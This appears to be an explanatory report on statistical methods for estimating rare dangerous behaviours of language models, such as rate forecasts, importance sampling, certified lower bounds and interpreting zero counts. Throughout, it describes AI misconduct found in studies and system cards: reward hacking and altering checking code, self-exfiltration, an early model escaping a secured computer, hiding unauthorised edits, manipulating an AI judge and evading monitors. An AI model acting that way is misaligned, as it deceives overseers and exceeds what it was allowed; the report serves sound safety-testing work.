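The forecast assumes that the highest scores in use continue the line through the highest scores in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on real user messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. The behaviour they tested for was starting the reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast for the worst query was too low. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for the other 2,050.

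The forecast's error has several sources. One is noise from having only a few high scores, which usually pushes the forecast up and may be why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. Another is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the true scores rise faster than a straight line. The most dangerous error arises when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test doesn't.

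This last error can be large. Suppose the earlier example also included a trigger phrase that appears in one query out of 50,000 and raises the elicitation probability to 90%. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of containing no query with the trigger. The line would then still predict a worst case of 1.7% among 100,000 queries, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of them would contain the trigger. The tester could not detect this error from the test scores, because queries without the trigger carry no information about it.

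Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They train the model so that forecasts from small random samples of a large set of inputs match its behaviour on the rest of the set. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the worst cases worse. This seems promising for known kinds of input, but it can't help with a trigger that nobody has included in the large set.

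The forecast also assumes that test queries come from the same source as queries in use, and small differences in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. An elicitation probability therefore applies to one exact text and is a poor guide to other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues could still use a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the unseen ones, because both groups came from the same source.

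### Making the behaviour common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling takes a different approach. The tester makes the behaviour artificially common, counts it, and then corrects for the change. If p(y) is the original model's probability of producing an output y, and q(y) is the altered model's probability, each occurrence counts with the weight

w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

The average of these weights over all the samples, counting clean samples as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries and the altered model gives it 20% of the time. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.00005. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will contain the answer, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.00005/500, or 1 in 100,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would almost certainly not have produced the harmful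 answer at all.

The method can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the original model also misbehaves in a second way, 9 times in 100,000, which the altered model does only once in a million. The true rate of misbehaviour is then 1 in 10,000. A batch of 500 samples has a 99.95% chance of containing no examples of the second kind, in which case the estimate will stay near 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. About one batch in 2,000 will contain an example, and the estimate from that batch will be about 18%. The estimates are correct on average over a huge number of batches, but a tester who runs only one will almost certainly get a falsely reassuring estimate.

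Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this approach to language models in a deliberately simple setting. They fed random strings to three small models, with one, two and four layers, and studied how often each would choose a particular token next. The models always chose the most likely token, so only the input was random. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs, then limited each method to about 65,000.

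Two of the methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Two others used activation extrapolation, which works without finding any occurrence of the token. The better of these two records the model's internal activity just before it chooses a token, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real records into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The method treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

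Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these tests, but it works only if someone can find examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore remained interested in extrapolation. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a given output. Anyone who knows how the function scrambles its input can still work out how often each output should appear.

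A weakness of the comparison is that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using known true rates, which a tester would not have. They did this partly to avoid estimates of zero, which their measure of error could not handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their own method was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, activation extrapolation could do better because of its upward bias. Many developers would accept that bias when testing for a behaviour such as self-exfiltration.

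Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be divided into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses increasingly severe responses as the steps. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but keep shifting the sampling budget towards partial answers that look likely to end in the failure. All of these methods need some signal of progress towards the behaviour, which may not exist if a model goes from ordinary work to sabotage in one step.

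Other researchers have kept the query fixed and studied the randomness in the model's output, which is closer to how a real model fails. Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activity that pushes it towards unsafe answers. Their estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to favour the event while staying close to the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this took over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling on average. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

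A developer that has trained a failure out of a model can also use the earlier version to estimate how often the failure still occurs. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) calculate how the training changed each token's probability, then reverse the change and continue past the earlier version until the failure is common. They measure how quickly the failure rate changes at that point and extrapolate back to the trained model. In one test, a model had to complete a line of security code without writing a comparison that could leak a secret. Two thousand ordinary runs typically contained no failures, but 124 of 1,024 amplified runs failed.

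In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for failures as rare as about 1 in 100,000. The method suits a developer that wants to know how well a specific piece of safety training worked. It is of little use when the developer never trained against the behaviour, because there is then no training change to reverse.

### Lower bounds that are certain

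Every method so far gives an estimate that could be wrong in either direction. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate lower bounds that never exceed the true probability. They treat all the possible answers to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. If a branch begins with a token of probability 0.001 and reaches a harmful word through a token of probability 0.02, the model will take that branch 2 times in 100,000 on average. The probabilities of all the harmful branches found so far add up to a lower bound on the chance of a harmful answer, because exploring further can only add to the sum.

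The tree is far too large to explore fully, so the method uses the model's internal activity to pick out the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and follows those first. If it chooses poorly, the bound is still correct but less useful. The table shows results for two prompts at temperature 1, with a budget of 1,000 tokens for each method.

| Model | Lower bound from the tree | Harmful answers in ordinary sampling | 95% upper bound from sampling |
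|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 2 in 100 trillion | 0 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4 in 10 million | 0 | 5% |

A lower bound above zero shows that the model can give a harmful answer to the prompt. It can also give a developer grounds to reject a model. If the developer's limit for the Llama prompt were 1 in 10 million, this result would exceed it, even though ordinary sampling found nothing. But a low lower bound does not show that the true rate is low. The true rate for Phi-4 could be 2 in 100 trillion or 20%, and both would be consistent with the table. An upper bound from the same tree would require checking nearly all the harmless branches, which the search skips.

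Some of the bounds are also too small to matter. At a temperature of 0.4, the bound for Phi-4 was about 4 in 10 billion trillion trillion. At that rate, a developer could run the prompt a billion times a day for the age of the universe and not expect to see a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues write that the harmful answers they found show that the model "cannot be certified for safety". This is true if "safe" means a rate of exactly zero, but almost no language model could meet that standard.

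The bounds are certain only for the researchers' definition of harm. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed words, so a warning that mentioned one of them would count too. The method also assumes that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. That assumption works for leaked instructions but less well for an agent that starts doing something dangerous and then stops.

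### Long agent episodes

Length is the largest gap between these methods and the behaviours that worry developers most. A successful self-exfiltration might take hundreds of commands, with tool outputs in between, and no single word or sentence represents it. The table shows what researchers have tested so far.

| Work | Rarest rates or largest sets checked | What the model produced |
|---|---|---|
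| Wu and Hilton | 1 in 1 billion | One token |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in 1 billion | Up to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | Short pieces of code |
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000 | One answer, without prior reasoning |
| Jones and colleagues | 90,000 queries for the worst case | A set sentence, a key word or a multiple-choice answer |

Importance sampling gets harder as outputs get longer, because an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the altered model makes each token of a dangerous output 5% less likely than the original does, the output's weight is about 13 after 50 tokens and about 2 × 10²² after 1,000. The altered model would then almost never produce that output, and the estimate would miss it. Yang and colleagues warn that nobody can use the weights observed in a sample to certify that the altered model covers unseen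 outputs. Their work was motivated by agents, but they mostly measured whether particular words appeared.

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of a specific answer depends on that reasoning, so a tester cannot calculate it in one step and has to average over many samples of reasoning. Angell and colleagues set out formulas for reasoning models and for multi-turn conversations but did not test them, because of the computation required.

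One technique might carry over to agents. To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed the exact chance that a given word would appear somewhere in an output. They ran the original model normally and added up the probability that the word would come next at each position, stopping if it appeared. The average of these sums equals the true chance, and runs in which the word never appears still contribute to it. If reward tampering always began with one recognisable command, a tester could do the same for that command, even if no episode contained tampering. An average total of one in a million per episode would then be the estimated rate of tampering.

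Real agents can tamper with a reward in many ways, some of which begin with ordinary-looking steps. The probability of tampering may also be concentrated in a few episodes in which the model has already started to plan something dangerous. If the tester's 10,000 episodes include none of these, the summed probabilities will be close to zero in every episode tested, and the estimate will be much too low for the same reason that an ordinary count of zero can be.

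A more practical approach is to cut off a recorded episode just before the model could do harm and have the model continue from there many times, as Anthropic did with its break-ins. This measures the elicitation probability at that moment, but not how often models reach such moments. If they are rare, the tester still has to estimate their rate by counting.

### Searching for failures

Testers can search for a failure instead of waiting for one or extrapolating towards it. They can have another model rewrite prompts until one works, use the model's gradients to find effective text, or train the model to show the behaviour. Searching has clear advantages over random sampling when a single occurrence would be unacceptable. It can find in hours a failure that random queries would not reach in years, and it gives the developer a concrete case to study and fix. It also resembles deliberate attacks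 more closely, because attackers don't choose their queries at random.

But finding a failure this way does not establish how often it occurs in use. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that attack generators show whether someone can break a model's safeguards, not how likely realistic users are to do so. A search may find a query that produces the behaviour 90% of the time but contains a string of symbols no user would type, so it adds almost nothing to the rate in use. Jones and colleagues count this as a false positive. A search can also produce false negatives if it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on prompts that almost work.

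Importance sampling can turn the results of some searches into an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in use. Wu and Hilton point out that it works with any search method, as long as the tester can calculate how likely the search was to try each input and how likely that input is in use. The first probability is hard to calculate when a human expert improvises the inputs, and the second is hard to calculate for real users, whose messages don't come from a known formula.

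A tester who can't calculate those probabilities can instead study the situation that caused the failure. The tester first identifies which of its features matter, for example that the task is impossible and the scoring code is writable. The tester then measures how often the model misbehaves in new scenarios with those features, and uses records of real use to estimate how often such situations occur. Multiplying the two rates gives a lower bound on the overall rate, since other situations may also lead to the behaviour. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the tester has described the situation.

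Forecasts can help testers choose how to search. Jones and colleagues considered a tester with a fixed budget who could generate many attacks with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Their forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

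Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation to searching partly because deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. Testers who push an agent into attempting self-exfiltration need a sandbox that works, and Anthropic's break-ins happened because a test environment was less isolated than the people running it believed.

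## What it means for a behaviour to appear from zero

Developers often compare a model before and after a stage of training. If a dangerous behaviour appears only afterwards, whether the counts support the conclusion that training created it depends largely on how many episodes were run before that stage.

In a hypothetical test, reward tampering occurs 40 times in 30,000 episodes after training and never in the baseline. If the baseline also had 30,000 episodes, training almost certainly raised the rate. If it had only 1,000, a baseline model with the same rate as the trained one would still have a 26% chance of showing no tampering.

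### Comparing some occurrences with none

The exact conditional test compares two such counts without relying on approximations that fail at zero. It takes the total number of occurrences as given and asks how they would divide between the two groups if training had changed nothing. Let N₁ be the number of episodes after training and N₀ the number in the baseline. If the behaviour is rare and the two rates are equal, each occurrence falls in the trained group with probability

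N₁/(N₀ + N₁)

If the behaviour were equally likely in both groups, with 30,000 episodes in each, every occurrence would have a one-half chance of falling in the trained group. The chance that all 40 did would be (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. With only 1,000 baseline episodes, the chance would be (30,000/31,000)^40, or 27%. The earlier figure of 26% is slightly lower because it estimates the rate from the trained model alone.

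The same reasoning shows how much the rate must have risen. If training multiplied it by R, each occurrence falls in the trained group with probability R × N₁/(N₀ + R × N₁). For k occurrences after training and none before, setting the kth power of this to 5% and solving for R gives

R = (N₀/N₁) × c/(1 − c), where c = 0.05^(1/k)

For 40 occurrences and equal groups, R is 12.9, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate rose at least about 13-fold. The data put no upper limit on the increase, because the baseline rate could be arbitrarily close to zero.

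With 1,000 baseline episodes, the formula gives 0.43, so training could have cut the rate by more than half. By the rule of three, 1,000 baseline episodes without the behaviour are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, more than twice the 0.13% measured after training. Running more episodes after training would hardly help. The tester needs a larger baseline, and about 2,330 episodes without the behaviour would be enough to reject equal rates.

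The next table assumes 30,000 episodes in each group and no occurrences in the baseline.

| Occurrences after training | Chance of this split if the rates are equal | Lower bound on the new rate divided by the old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.9 |
| 40 | 1 in 1 trillion | 13 |

Three occurrences against none are therefore weak evidence of a change, even though "from zero to three" sounds like the arrival of something new.

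Repeated scenarios affect this test differently from a single upper bound. If the tester ran the same scenarios equally often with both models, 40 occurrences in the trained model and none in the other show that the models differ, though if all 40 came from one scenario, they show a difference only in that scenario. To draw a conclusion about other scenarios, the tester can count scenarios instead of episodes. Suppose the behaviour appeared in eight scenarios, always in the trained model only. If the models did not differ, the chance of that result would be 1 in 256. With one scenario, it would be 1 in 2. If the two models faced different scenarios, one unusually tempting scenario could account for the whole gap.

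For common behaviours, researchers use Fisher's exact test, which also accounts for each episode counting only once. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies it to experiments on reward tampering in reinforcement learning. In one comparison, none of the 20 runs where tampering was possible solved the task, while all 20 runs where it was impossible did. There are about 138 billion ways to choose which 20 of 40 runs succeed, so the chance of this split is about one in 138 billion. Twenty runs per group are enough to detect a change from always to never, but would almost certainly miss a change from never to once in 1,000.

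### A published comparison

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took improper shortcuts in tasks they could have solved honestly. The shortcuts included reading hidden answers, faking intermediate results and altering the code that checked the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took such shortcuts in 0% of cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The two DeepSeek models share the same design and initial training on text. Developers then trained DeepSeek-V3 mainly on example answers and DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of one to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts separately, each model attempted 180 tasks, and the two rates correspond to 1 and 25 exploits. If the models' true rates were equal, a split this uneven would have about a 1 in 2.5 million chance of occurring. The higher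 rate is at least about five times the lower one. Tasks in the same chain are not independent, which weakens this evidence somewhat.

Given the counts, the two models almost certainly differ, but reinforcement learning may not be the reason. Thaman calls this a controlled observational comparison because any part of the later training could differ between the models.

On the same assumption, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no exploits in 180 tasks and DeepSeek-V3 produced one. The upper bound on Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate is 1.7%, well above DeepSeek-V3's measured rate, so the test is no evidence that only one of them takes shortcuts.

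### Why the baseline was zero

Even when the rate of a behaviour has clearly risen, the baseline test may have recorded no cases for several reasons. The true rate was zero only if the model was unable to produce the behaviour. Otherwise, the model may have produced it too rarely for the test to detect, produced it without the testers noticing, or met no situation that prompted it.

A tester can check whether the baseline model was able to tamper by telling it to. If it succeeds, it already had the ability, and training changed how often it chooses to tamper. If it refuses, the tester still doesn't know whether it could. When Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, the model refused to engage with stealing weights, even under pressure. When a simulated user told another early version to escape a secured computer, it did so and gained broad internet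 access. The weights were on a different computer, so the escape didn't show that the model could steal them, but the refusals didn't rule that out.

If the behaviour was *possible but very rare*, running the baseline model on more episodes or using methods for estimating small probabilities may reveal it. A behaviour that soon becomes common once training rewards it was probably already occurring occasionally, because reinforcement learning directly strengthens only what the model does during training. If the baseline model tampers once in a billion episodes, for example, a million training episodes have only a 0.1% chance of containing a case to reward.

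*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct way to study this. Before reinforcement learning begins, the researchers train some copies of a model to make a target phrase more likely and others to make it less likely. A developer could do the same with a harmless stand-in for reward tampering, to learn how rare a behaviour can be at the start and still emerge during reinforcement learning.

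But a behaviour can also become common without being rewarded. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which learning to reward hack greatly increased deception and the sabotage of safety research. In such cases, we can infer little about the baseline rate from how quickly the behaviour became common.

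A third possibility is that the baseline model showed the behaviour and nobody noticed. METR compared two ways of finding reward hacking in the same set of runs by an older Claude model. One flagged unusually high scores for people to inspect, and the other used an AI monitor. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from overlaps like this. The monitor caught two of the three cases that the score check found, which suggests it catches about two-thirds of all cases. Since it found four, there were probably about six in total, including one that neither method found. The estimate is very rough because the counts are so small, and it is too low if both methods tend to miss the same kind of case. METR concluded that its counts might be significant underestimates.

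Thaman checked for missed exploits by reading 50 randomly chosen runs that the automated rules had not flagged, and found none. Finding none in 50 is still consistent with exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs, which is many times the rates reported for the models with the lowest rates.

Counting only successful attempts can also produce a zero. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to a benchmark in 18 independent runs and succeeded in two. A developer that counted only successes would have had about an even chance of finding none in a test a third as large.

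If the developer improved its detector between the two tests, it should run the new detector on the old transcripts. This can show whether the behaviour is new or the old detector missed it, and it takes far fewer resources than running new episodes.

Finally, the baseline may have been zero only in *the situations tested*. METR found that OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, and on one task o3 reward hacked in every run. If METR had tested an early version of o3 on HCAST and a later one on RE-Bench, it would have seen a large jump even if the two versions were identical. METR suggests that o3 may have reward hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function.

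Difficulty can have a similar effect. Models that almost never exploited Thaman's standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses shortcuts only while an honest solution remains within reach. To rule out difficulty as the cause, the developer has to run the baseline model on the same scenarios in which the new model misbehaved.

### Steady growth that looks like a threshold

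A behaviour that becomes steadily more common from one version to the next can seem to appear suddenly, because testers don't observe it until its rate is high enough. In this invented example, the rate rises tenfold with each version and the developer runs 30,000 episodes every time.

| Version | True rate | Average number of occurrences | Chance of a zero count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 97% |
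| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Almost zero |

The developer would typically record the behaviour 0, 0, 3 and 30 times. It might conclude that something changed in the third version, although the rate grew by the same factor each time. The size of the test determines where the behaviour seems to start. With 300 episodes per version, the developer would probably see nothing even in the fourth version, while with three million it would probably see the behaviour in the first.

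The two zeros do little to distinguish steady growth from a sudden start. Both counts are certain to be zero if the behaviour was impossible in versions 1 and 2, but there is still a 72% chance that both are zero if it grew as in the table. The zeros therefore favour a sudden start by a factor of only 1.4.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model the delay this causes. They rank dangers on a single scale of severity and take the most severe danger that any test detects as the estimate for a model. In their model a test can miss a danger but never invents one, so the estimate is a lower bound. Suppose the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with detection rate k. When a model has passed a danger threshold by a distance d, the chance that no test has yet shown this is

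e^(−k × d)

This has the same form as the chance of a zero count, so the rule of three applies. The AI has to be 3/k past the threshold before the testers have a 95% chance of knowing it has crossed. More sensitive tests shorten the delay but don't remove it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current estimate. They admit that measuring the sensitivity of real tests is hard, so their mathematical model is more useful for comparing testing plans than for predicting a date.

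### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have mostly debated apparent thresholds in useful skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly once models reach a certain size or amount of computation. It adds that this suddenness is contested.

In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers had created many of the jumps by using all-or-nothing scores and too few test questions. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability q^5.

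| Each token right | Whole answer right | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 78% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 4% |
| 70% | 17% | Almost zero |
| 90% | 59% | Almost zero |

The model improves by equal steps in the first column, but its test score would probably stay at zero for the first two rows and then climb quickly.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The jump turned into steady improvement when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match. The researchers also made image models appear to improve suddenly by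 choosing suitable scores. They concluded that some reported sudden changes were products of the analysis, not that sudden changes never happen.

A smoother score helps a developer see a danger coming, but the danger can still arrive quickly. Suppose self-exfiltration takes ten steps, and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. At 50% per step it completes about one attempt in 1,000, at 80% about one in nine, and at 95% about six in ten. A developer that measures single steps will see the improvement early, but the harm depends on whether whole attempts succeed, and that all-or-nothing score rises steeply.

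Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, raise a similar objection to changing the score. They keep the original score and measure it more finely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a set number are correct, usually one or two, or until it reaches a limit of about 100,000 samples. It estimates the success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of samples.

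This showed that small models which ordinary tests would score at zero sometimes succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and that the rate rose steadily with size. For all three tasks they first tried, the success rate closely followed

exp(−c × size^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), then predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. On one set of programming problems they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. That accuracy was partly luck, since their other three predictions by the same method were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. Even the worst is impressive for a task on which the model succeeded only 0.26% of the time.

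Stopping at the first success overestimates the success rate on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the estimates average about 11 times that. Stopping at the second success reduces the average to about twice the true rate. This bias makes the weakest models look better than they are, but it can't explain why they succeed at all.

Finer measurement did not make every task predictable. In a second set of eight tasks, which required models to follow deliberately unusual patterns, success on five grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with up to 100,000 attempts at each of 20 questions. By the rule of three, their average success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 in a million.

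### Evidence that some changes are abrupt

Later work found jumps that don't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two sets of exam questions to test models at different points in training. It measures both the share of questions answered correctly and the probability the model assigns to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. Both measures began to improve only after the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

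*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharper jumps in Pythia, a family of small open models. It compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with runs of the same size differing only in their random starting point. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs. Some runs at the smaller sizes never learned the task, but all the runs at the two largest sizes did.

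Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause. A language model contains attention heads, parts that control which earlier words it draws on when predicting the next one. The researchers took the copy of the model saved just before a jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the copy saved just after. Because this change alone produced most of the improvement, it is better evidence of a real internal change than a steep curve would be.

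Whether a change looks abrupt still depends on how often someone measures it. Late in training, the saved copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so the change could have been gradual within that interval. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were far simpler than the behaviours that worry safety testers. But a developer that tests only a few versions of a model could easily miss the middle of such a change.

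Differences between training runs can also make a series of models misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in the training data. At many sizes, some models did well and others did badly, with few in between. The same task could show a sudden jump with size or smooth improvement, depending on which runs the researchers picked.

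If dangerous behaviours develop in the same way, the tester faces a second sampling problem. Suppose a training method produces a model that tampers with its reward in three runs out of ten. A developer that trains one model has a 70% chance of getting one that doesn't tamper, and could learn nothing about the next run from even a million clean episodes. If each training run counts as one trial, a single clean run gives an upper bound of 95% on the proportion of runs that produce a tampering model. However, all this research concerns abilities, and nobody has shown that a willingness to tamper or escape follows the same pattern.

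There is evidence that some behaviours appear suddenly and others grow gradually, so a developer shouldn't assume either in advance. If one version never showed the behaviour in testing and the next one does, the developer can test versions saved in between, with enough episodes to detect low rates. If the behaviour grew steadily, it should occur a few times in those versions. A jump is more likely to be real if it remains when the developer tests versions saved closer and closer together.

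### A behaviour that disappears

The same problems arise when a behaviour falls to zero. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that in under 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions did something they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide it. One version found a way to edit files without permission and kept the edits out of the change history. Anthropic has seen no clear case of this in the final version.

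The table lists this rate and others from Anthropic's monitoring. For each rate, it gives the number of clean interactions, transcripts or completions needed to bring the upper bound down to that rate.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Clean units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a disallowed action | Under 0.001% of interactions | 300,000 |
| Hiding a disallowed action in Claude Code, a programming tool | Under 1 in 1 million transcripts | 3 million |
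| Getting around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions | 30,000 |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | 30,000 |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a security flaw and then "finding" it | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% of completions | 1.5 million |

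Anthropic found no clear case of the dishonest acts in the final version, but that version still posted confidential material. In fewer than ten cases, earlier versions also tried to manipulate an AI judge that had rejected their work. The monitoring found no such attempts in the final version.

To show that the final version hides its actions in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, Anthropic would need about 300,000 interactions without a case. Showing that the rate fell is harder, because "under 0.001%" is only a ceiling on the old rate. If the old rate was really one in a million, an unchanged model would have a 74% chance of showing no cases in 300,000 interactions.

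The uncertainty in the old count also matters. Suppose Anthropic had found ten cases in a million interactions with the earlier versions (again an invented count). By the conditional test, 300,000 interactions with the final version would all be clean 7% of the time even if the rate had not changed. Bringing that probability below 5% would take about 350,000 clean interactions. Anthropic gives the rates as percentages without the counts, so readers can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

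The training figures can't serve as the baseline either. In a review of several hundred thousand transcripts from training, Anthropic found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. About a fifth of those attempts succeeded. More generally, the model gave itself more access than the task allowed in about 0.2% of episodes. These rates are far higher than those from internal use, but the tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show that the model improved.

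There are reasons besides the counts to believe the final version is better. Anthropic changed the training several times with these incidents in mind, and nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents in internal use involved earlier versions. Anthropic doesn't say the problem is gone, and it warns that cover-ups may be more common where hiding something is a more obvious option.

A clean record is especially hard to interpret when the behaviour is concealment, because a model that got better at hiding things would produce the same record as one that stopped. METR similarly wrote in 2025 that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, testers would need to check more carefully, since penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

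The model's internal activity could help distinguish the two. When earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid their actions, Anthropic found internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic could check for the same activity across the final version's transcripts, which wouldn't depend on what the model writes. It could test this search on the known cases from earlier versions to confirm that it detects them.
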